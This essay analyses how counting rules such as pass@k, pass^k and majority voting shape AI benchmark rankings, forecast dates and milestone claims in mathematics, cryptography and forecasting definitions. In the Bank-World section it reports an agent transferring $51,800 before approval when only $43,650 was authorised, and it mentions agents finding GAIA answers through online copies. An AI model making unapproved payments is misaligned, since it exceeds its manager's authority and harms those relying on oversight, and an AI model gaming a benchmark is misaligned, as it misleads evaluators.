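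Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, found an even clearer reversal. The benchmark has 50 tasks in two simulated banks, and four models made eight attempts at each. In half of the tasks, the agent works with a simulated manager who supplies information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions. The results on these 25 tasks were:

| Model | pass@1 | Never | Sometimes | Always | pass@8 | pass^8 |
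|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 | 16 | 2 | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 | 18 | 1 | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 | 22 | 0 | 88% | 0% |

The models' ranking at pass@8 is the reverse of their ranking at pass^8, and neither matches the ranking at pass@1. Grok 4.7's failures were close to random, with a correlation of 0.12 between attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol's correlation was 0.75, so most of its failures recurred on the same tasks. The reversal did not hold on the 25 tasks without a manager, where GPT-6.1 Sol led at pass@1 and pass^8 and tied with Grok 4.7 for the lead at pass@8.

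With 25 tasks, each one moves these scores by four points. Rupawalla found that the differences in pass@1 on the tasks with a manager were inconclusive, and the pass@8 and pass^8 rankings need the same caution.

Rupawalla's records of what the agents did include both kinds of failure. In one task, an agent has to credit a customer for returned payments and charge the processing fees. The agents charged the fees twice in 27 of 32 attempts, and each model did so in at least five of its eight, so retrying would rarely have helped. In one attempt at another task, Gemini found that a revised request was still awaiting approval and transferred $51,800 anyway, although the manager had authorised only $43,650. In a different attempt at that task, Gemini waited for approval before sending the money.

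### Turning counting rules into dates

A forecaster can also express the difference between rules as time, by asking how much later a model will meet the stricter one. This requires a link between success rate and task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one for METR's data: an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its half-life is its 50% time horizon. If h is that horizon and t is the length of the task,

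success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

Suppose now that a forecaster says AI "can do" tasks of a given length once the score on them reaches 50%. The date depends on the rule behind the score:

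- For pass@8 to be 50%, the chance that all eight attempts fail must be one half, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/8), or about 0.083. The model has this success rate on tasks 3.6 times as long as its horizon.
- For pass^8 to be 50%, p must be 0.5^(1/8), or about 0.917. The model has this success rate on tasks one eighth as long as its horizon. In the half-life model, succeeding eight times at a short task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task eight times as long.

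The same model therefore "can do" tasks about 29 times as long under pass@8 as under pass^8. The horizon has to double about 4.8 times before a newer model meets pass^8 on tasks where an earlier model just met pass@8. This takes about 17 months at the doubling time of about 3.6 months that Faisal gives for recent models, and would have taken almost three years at the seven months that METR measured in early 2025. At the faster pace, models meet the single-attempt standard on those tasks about 7 months after pass@8 and 11 months before pass^8.

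A majority vote among eight attempts gives nearly the same date as a single attempt if all the wrong answers agree. If no two of them agree, the vote succeeds on tasks up to about 2.3 times as long as the horizon, so its date is a few months earlier.

### Testing the half-life model

The model predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model when Ord wrote, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. For GPT-5, the ratio was only 0.18. In Zhao's reanalysis of ten newer AI models with long horizons, nine had ratios of 0.25 or less.

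Success rates thus fall more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. The choice of curve matters little for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that an exponential curve and METR's logistic curve ranked models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons on Project Euler's mathematical programming problems. The choice matters much more for the date conversion, which depends on success rates of 8% and 92%, far from the middle of the curve.

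The slower fall has two possible explanations. An agent might become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, which Zhao reports was Ord's conclusion in February 2026. Or tasks of the same length might differ in difficulty, so that the easy ones keep the average success rate up at long lengths. Zhao proves that the shape of the curve isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same shape.

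Repeated attempts at the same task have the same result more often than the half-life model allows. If every task had a constant failure rate, the length at which four attempts all succeed half of the time would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, even if tasks of the same length differed in difficulty. In METR's data, the ordinary horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times that length, according to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. Zhao also cites Fithian's study of METR's data, which found that 83% of the sets of attempts had the same result throughout, against about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

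Zhao's equations make it possible to redo the conversion with this extra agreement. They set the chance that r attempts all succeed at length t equal to the single-attempt success rate at length r^a × t. In the half-life model a is 1, whereas Merlet Echavarría's result implies about 0.62. Pass@8 then follows from the scores for groups of one to eight attempts:

pass@8 = Σ (−1)^(r+1) × C(8, r) × pass^r, summed over r from 1 to 8

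The table compares four assumptions, using a doubling time of 3.6 months. The second and third use the logistic curve that fits GPT-5's two horizons.

| Assumption | Task length at 50% pass@8 | Task length at 50% pass^8 | Doublings between them | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model, equally hard tasks at each length | 3.6 horizons | 1/8 of a horizon | 4.8 | 17 |
| GPT-5's curve, equally hard tasks at each length | 19 horizons | 1/19 of a horizon | 8.6 | 31 |
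| GPT-5's curve, with the agreement seen in METR's data | 2.4 horizons | 1/3.6 of a horizon | 3.1 | 11 |
| Every task always or never solved | 1 horizon | 1 horizon | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why it is risky to replace the half-life model with a better-fitting curve while still treating all failures as random. The flatter curve puts the two dates much further apart. But the curve is probably flatter partly because tasks differ from one another, and those differences should bring the dates closer together.

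The third row has the best support. It implies that, at GPT-5's 50% horizon, at least one of six attempts would succeed on 67% of tasks, and all six would succeed on 29%. METR found roughly two thirds and one third for tasks of about that length. If those tasks were all equally hard, the figures would have been 98% and 2%. But the 11-month estimate combines one model's curve with an average over many models, and it assumes that difficulty varies by the same amount at every length.

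Ord's half-life model makes the simplifying assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task, and this has also failed a direct test. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result, with eight attempts at each chain. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the same 24 steps began a chain of 48, it got them right in 573. A second model showed a larger effect on longer chains. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused much of the difference. This result makes it risky to extrapolate from short tasks to long ones by multiplying success rates, although arithmetic chains are very different from software projects.

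### Whether reliability has lagged behind accuracy

The conversion assumes that performance under strict and loose rules improves at the same pace. But Rabanser and colleagues reported that agents' accuracy had risen while their reliability had barely improved. Their first announcement, *New Paper*, covered 18 months of model releases, and the final version covers 24. They found moderate gains in reliability on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench and hardly any on the web and file tasks of GAIA.

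The finding held after two corrections. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. The team also closed three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the benchmark. Princeton's tracker, updated with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, reports a noticeable jump in accuracy but much smaller gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the study can't show whether GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 follow the same pattern.

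A flat overall reliability score does not mean that pass^k has not improved, because the score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness had little room to improve, since all 15 agents already scored between 0.84 and 0.99. Some progress on hard tasks lowers the consistency score, because failing every time counts as consistent. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 0% to 50%, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though its pass^8 rises slightly.

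The tracker's leaderboard also suggests a closer link between accuracy and reliability than the headline does. Across the 15 agents, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.92. The four most accurate agents have outcome consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87, while the other eleven average 0.69. The last-place agent completes 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the first-place agent completes 74.6% and scores 0.87. The first-place agent's failure rate is 70% lower, and its reliability score is 58% closer to perfect. The difference in reliability is still the smaller of the two, but by much less than the raw scores seem to suggest.

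Part of this link comes from how the score is calculated, since an agent that tends to be confident will score better on predictability if it usually succeeds. This objection applies less to the link with outcome consistency, but an agent that completes 80% of tasks can't have as many mixed results as one that completes half.

METR's 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate in the 2025 data, doubling every 212 and 213 days, which is separate evidence against a growing lag. The 80% horizon stayed a nearly constant number of months behind the 50% horizon. It would have grown more slowly if agents had been getting better at succeeding occasionally but not at succeeding often. However, pass^8 requires a success rate far above 80%, and horizons at 99% could behave differently.

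A newer model can improve under one rule and get worse under another, and the rule that favours it can differ between benchmarks. On the audit tasks, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same pass@1. The newer model passed more tasks at least once in eight tries (34 against 29) but fewer every time (six against eight), so it improved on pass@8 and declined slightly on pass^8. On ThinkingBox's office workflows, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was well behind GPT-5.4 at pass@20 and well ahead at pass^20. One benchmark is therefore not enough to label a release "more reliable".

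Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. If that is right, developers may have to train for consistency directly.

### When a benchmark looks finished

As AI improves, pass@k reaches its maximum early and pass^k starts to rise late. The table below shows this for a benchmark whose tasks all take people the same time. The 50% horizon starts at one eighth of the time a task takes and doubles every 3.6 months. The first pair of scores uses the half-life model with equally hard tasks, and the second pair uses GPT-5's curve with the agreement between attempts seen in METR's data.

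| Months | Horizon as a multiple of task length | pass@8, random failures | pass^8, random failures | pass@8, partly fixed failures | pass^8, partly fixed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 3% | 0% | 26% | 6% |
| 3.6 | 1/4 | 40% | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 7.2 | 1/2 | 90% | 0% | 54% | 17% |
| 10.8 | 1 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 69% | 26% |
| 14.4 | 2 | 100% | 6% | 80% | 38% |
| 18.0 | 4 | 100% | 25% | 88% | 52% |
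| 21.6 | 8 | 100% | 50% | 93% | 66% |

With random failures, pass@8 reaches 95% about six months before pass^8 reaches even 5%. After 10.8 months, a team using pass@8 could retire the benchmark as solved while a team using pass^8 reported that the same model could hardly do the tasks. Over the next 11 months, pass@8 would barely change, although the chance of failing a single attempt would drop from 50% to 8%.

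With partly fixed failures, both scores climb gradually and neither is close to 0% or 100% for most of the period. At 10.8 months they are 69% and 26%, still far enough apart to change a headline. Pass@8 also takes longer to reach its maximum, because the model fails some tasks on all eight attempts. On the audit benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 gained ten points from a second attempt but only about one from its last two attempts.

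Benchmarks that models have nearly solved can look much like the random case. On *Humanity's First Exam*, family pass@4 could no longer rank the top five models, while family pass^4 still left an average of 14 points to gain. Pass@k is more useful on a benchmark that models have only started to solve. In the first row of the table, a model with random failures solves 0.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 3% within eight attempts. A developer who tracked only pass^8 would see zeros for most of the following year.

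## Which rule milestone claims and definitions use

Developers who announce that an AI has reached a milestone rarely say which counting rule they used. Readers can often infer it if the developer discloses how many attempts the AI made and who chose among them. Some of the best-known claims need only one success, while others follow the rules of a contest or report a success rate. Forecasters often leave the rule unspecified too when they define future milestones.

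### One proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that controls the spacing of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof.

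A statement is a theorem if a valid proof of it exists, so one valid proof settles the mathematical question, and its reader doesn't need to know how many other attempts failed. Most scientific evidence is different because the failed attempts matter. If a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one trial looks like a success. Anyone who sees only that trial needs to know about the others.

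The argument relies on the checker rejecting bad proofs. If a checker wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, a system that submitted a million bad proofs would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used checkers by different authors in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

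It is less clear what the proof shows about Claude. Anthropic describes an earlier request in which Claude produced a new related result but did not resolve the hypothesis, so Claude failed at least once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that describes the successful effort as months of repeated work with an expert guiding the model. Alpöge could use what he had learned from one session in the next, so the sessions were not k fresh attempts at the same task, and pass@k has no definite value here.

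The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, considers Alpöge perhaps the most successful individual at getting new theorems out of AI. He supposes that this success reflects both skill and better models with more compute, but doesn't know how much each contributes (Persiflage, 2026, *Initial Thoughts on RH*). The safest description is that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together. How often another mathematician would succeed with the same model is an open question.

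If AI systems try many famous problems and developers announce only the solved ones, those may just be the problems that happen to suit AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thinks this was a reasonable suspicion about earlier results but not about this one, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades. This is a good answer to the worry about picking problems afterwards, but it doesn't show how many attempts the proof took.

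### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

One success is the right standard here too, since failed attacks don't make a signature scheme any safer once a weakness is known. Anthropic said the work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Those figures are for a success, so they don't show what it would cost to break the next scheme. If attempts on nine other schemes had also cost $100,000 each and found nothing, the cost per broken scheme would be $1 million.

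### A success rate over a list of problems

"AI solved this problem" and "AI solves a tenth of such problems" are different claims, and the second needs the failures. OpenAI supplied some of them in October 2026, when it released results from an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises statistics on the number of attempted problems and puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had worked on about 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI released papers on 372 of them. The success rate depends on which of these results count:

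| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any released result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Most results that were not full solutions settled special cases. The last row is a lower bound, because a proof can be correct without a Lean version, but it also depends least on trust. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

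None of these percentages is necessarily a pass@1. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That describes the successful attempts, but not how many other prompts each problem received. Suppose the model had a 1% chance per prompt of solving each of 4,000 problems, and its developers prompted it ten times on each. They would expect to solve about 382 problems, each from a single prompt. The result would look much like OpenAI's, but the pass@1 would be 1% and the 9.6% success rate would be a pass@10.

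Outsiders can't easily find out which it was. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. They also couldn't rerun the problems, because OpenAI had not released the model. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, recommends that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community cannot use.

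Other figures for failures vary widely. In *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), Calegari passes on a rumour from August that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions, a rate of 2%. He doesn't vouch for the source but finds the figure plausible. A reader replied that OpenAI was also rumoured to have many unreleased results, which would make the true rate higher. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

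A company can change its success rate by choosing a different list of problems, so a fall from 45% to 9% would not mean that the model had got worse. The autumn results also came from a new model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of its training to 28 August, so the August rumour concerns an earlier system. A list drawn up by someone else gives a better comparison. The October release included results on 90 (18%) of the 500 problems that one website, using AI rankings, publicly lists as the most important in mathematics.

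A very small list of problems can still be useful if the list is fixed and every answer is checked. In an early 2026 test called First Proof, mathematicians posed ten research problems. The Sociable reports that AI systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review. Those models are now old, but the result still shows why confident answers can't simply be counted as successes under any of the rules.

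### Proteins that bind

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins. According to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature, designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed evidence of binding to all five targets tested in the laboratory, and about 11% of the designs bound.

These are two different scores from one experiment. "All five targets" requires only one success among the designs for each target, so it is a pass@k result. The 11% is the average success rate of a single design. The pass@k result may matter more to a drug researcher who can test many designs. If every design had an independent 11% chance, a batch of 20 would contain at least one binder about 90% of the time. But binding is only an early step towards a drug, so a researcher would want several binders to choose from.

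The 11% also measures the success of the whole process, not the language model's pass@1 alone. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so weaker designs may have been dropped before anyone tested them.

### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

Contests seem to avoid the problem, because they already have rules about time, help and submissions. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. Each model solved five of six problems and scored 35 out of 42. The contest's own graders marked Google's solutions, and three former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's.

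Both companies submitted one solution per problem, as human contestants do. But the rules for humans don't cover how many drafts a machine may write in parallel, or who may choose among them. Google disclosed that its model used "parallel thinking", which explores several solutions at once and combines them before answering. Neither company's announcement gave the number of candidate solutions per problem, so readers could not tell how much of the score came from selection.

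Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and former IMO contestant, warned about this on the day of OpenAI's announcement. He imagined changing the rules for human teams. The leader might give the students several days per problem, let them work together, or offer hints when they got stuck. The leader could also submit only the best of the six students' solutions, or withdraw the team without anyone knowing it had taken part if no solution was good enough. Tao pointed out that students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under some of these. He said he would not comment on AI results whose developers hadn't disclosed their methods before the contest.

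The quiet withdrawal is the most serious of these cases for anyone counting successes. If eight companies enter and only those with a gold-medal score announce their results, the published success rate is 100%, whatever the true rate is.

Tests of a public model soon illustrated Tao's point, since its results depended on the procedure used. MathArena gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same six problems, used the knockout tournament among 32 solutions, and found an average score of 13 points, well short of bronze. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then reported that the same model could solve five of the six, enough for gold, when it repeatedly checked and revised its own solutions. In their first version, they had also suggested a general method, such as induction, for two of the problems.

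### Two answers in ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The benchmark uses pass@2, so a solver gets two tries at each test grid and needs only one to be right. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says it allows a second try because some puzzles are ambiguous and a solver may reasonably misread them. Random guessing is still very unlikely to succeed in two tries, because every cell of the grid has to be right.

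In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which used 172 times as much compute. Many readers took the higher score as evidence that AI had reached human level on the test.

In AlphaCode's notation, these scores are closer to 2@6 and 2@1,024, not pass@6 and pass@1,024, because the benchmark accepted only two answers. The system had to narrow its samples to two without the answer key, which makes its score at 1,024 samples more impressive than an equal pass@1,024 score. ARC Prize published the sample sizes and relative compute but not how o3 chose its final answers, so readers couldn't tell whether it used a vote, a separate scorer or something else.

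The 87.5% result also came from a configuration of o3 that few people could use. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored about 53% at its medium setting.

### Problems solved in any run

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that software can check. Epoch AI has counted the problems that at least one model has solved in at least one run. In October 2025, these made up 57% of the problems in the three easier tiers, although GPT-5 alone solved fewer than half of them in 32 runs.

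This count is looser than pass@k in two ways. It combines different models, so no single model has to be able to solve every problem counted, and k grows whenever someone runs the benchmark again. If ten models each solve a problem 5% of the time, running each model ten times gives that problem a 99.4% chance of entering the count. The count can never fall, even if every new model is worse than the last. It makes sense for Epoch AI's purpose, which was to estimate how much of the benchmark existing models could solve, but it is a poor measure of progress from one model to the next.

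The answer key has also changed since then. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the full set now has 338 problems. A correct solution isn't counted if the key is wrong, however many runs there are, so percentages from before and after the update are not comparable. The 57% is not the current standing, because it is based on older models and the older answer key.

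### Sixty-one episodes in a hundred

Some milestone claims include a success rate from the start. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 test episodes.

This is a pass@1 score, and it is hard to mistake for an unqualified claim that "AI can control a humanoid robot." Like any average, it doesn't show whether the model did about six of the tasks reliably or succeeded about six times in ten at each. If the episodes are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for these ten tasks is about 51% to 70%. The result is weaker evidence about how the model would do on other tasks.

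### What Metaculus would accept as general AI

A forecast needs a definition that people can apply years later to a system nobody has seen. The forecasting site Metaculus has a widely cited question on when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. A single system has to meet four conditions, which use different rules:

| Condition | Operative words | Rule implied |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioning | "reliably pass", but "a single demonstration" is sufficient | One success |
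| Assemble a complicated model car | "a single demonstration" | One success |
| Answer questions in many academic subjects | at least 75% in every subject and "90% mean accuracy" | Average over questions |
| Solve interview-level programming problems | "top-1 strict accuracy of at least 90.0%" | One submission per problem |

The first condition can be read in two ways. A developer whose system passes such a test 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one pass in 20 tests. A forecaster who relies on the phrase "a single demonstration" would accept the one pass, while one who relies on the word "reliably" would want to know about the other 19 tests. Metaculus staff judge whether the test was well designed, so they could ask for the full record, but the condition doesn't require the developer to provide it.

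The condition on academic subjects requires a 90% average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, but has no rule for repeated answers. In December 2023, Google reported that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% using a method that samples 32 answers and takes the majority if enough of them agree. With the usual single answer, it scored 83.7%. Forecasters could have disagreed about whether AI had met the condition, depending on whether they accepted voting, until later models passed 90% with single answers.

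The programming condition is the most explicit. It uses the APPS benchmark, where strict accuracy means that a program passes every test case. It also distinguishes top-1 accuracy from top-k accuracy, which counts the best of k outputs, so a pass@k score does not qualify.

The question's condition doesn't clearly rule out best-of-n. Suppose a system writes 64 programs for each problem, runs them on the examples in the problem statement, and submits one. Its individual programs are right 84% of the time, and its submissions 92% of the time. One forecaster would count the condition as met, because the system submits a single answer and never sees the hidden tests. Another would not, because the system generated 64 outputs and picked the best, which they think the question excludes. The second forecaster would wait until the individual programs reached the required 90%. But if a developer moved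 the 64 drafts into one long response, that forecaster might accept the result without knowing that the system had selected from several drafts.

### High-level machine intelligence

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. They defined it as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047.

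The definition doesn't give a success rate or a number of attempts. "Better" makes human workers the standard, so the success rate a machine needs varies with how often people succeed. "More cheaply" limits k, since failed attempts cost money. "Unaided" seems to exclude having a human pick out the good attempts, but not having a program do it.

Suppose people do a task correctly 98% of the time for $100, and a machine does it correctly 60% of the time for $2 per attempt. With a free and perfect checker, the machine can try up to five times, which raises its success rate to 99% and costs at most $10. A survey respondent who counts the machine and checker as one system would conclude that machines already do the task better and more cheaply than people. Another respondent, thinking of single attempts, would compare 60% with 98% and expect to wait years. If no such checker exists, the second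 respondent's view is closer to what an employer would get.

"Every task" also means that a single exception would postpone the milestone, however well machines did on the rest. Respondents may not have read it so literally. Occupations consist of tasks, yet when the researchers asked some respondents instead about the full automation of all occupations, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later than for "every task". This difference suggests that the exact wording strongly affects people's answers, and that few of them work through its consequences.

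### Automated coders and researchers

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by the jobs an AI can do. It originally defined a "superhuman coder" as an AI that could "do the job of the best human coder" in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In the detailed definition, a company uses 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent on average finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

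A job standard measures what the system delivers, so retries are allowed if they fit within the time and compute limits. An agent that finishes each attempt 60 times as fast as the best engineer but succeeds only half the time needs two attempts on average. If tests catch every failure immediately, it meets the 30-fold target exactly, with a pass@1 of 50%. The compute limit stops a company from meeting the definition with an enormous k, as "more cheaply" does in the researchers' survey.

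But retries don't help with tasks the agents fail every time. If the agents always fail on the same 10% of a company's coding tasks, "on average" no longer has a clear meaning, because the time to finish those tasks is infinite. One forecaster might leave those tasks out of the average and conclude that the AI is a superhuman coder. Another would point out that the best human coder can do them, so the AI can't do that person's job.

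The project later replaced this milestone with an "automated coder", which can "fully automate" a leading AI company's coding and replace its entire coding staff. The project explains that, without any human coders, the company should progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Although "fully" seems to require the AI to do the stubborn 10% too, a company could conceivably meet this test while leaving some tasks undone, if the AI were fast enough at the rest.

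For the next milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", the AI has to automate all of AI research and development. Choosing a rule is harder here because research mixes two kinds of work. One good idea in a hundred may be enough if cheap experiments can identify it, which favours pass@k. An error in analysing those experiments can mislead everyone who builds on the result, which favours something closer to pass^k. The definition covers both kinds of work but sets no success rate for either.

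The forecasts do rest on evidence with a stated success rate. In *AI 2027*, the group extrapolated METR's time horizons at 80% success to estimate when the coder would arrive, then allowed for differences between METR's tasks and real work. A forecaster can therefore agree with the extrapolation and still dispute whether a given system meets the definition. In November 2026, everyone who wrote the group's latest update thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Forecasters may soon have to decide whether a system can replace those researchers if it matches them on most projects but regularly fails on a few.
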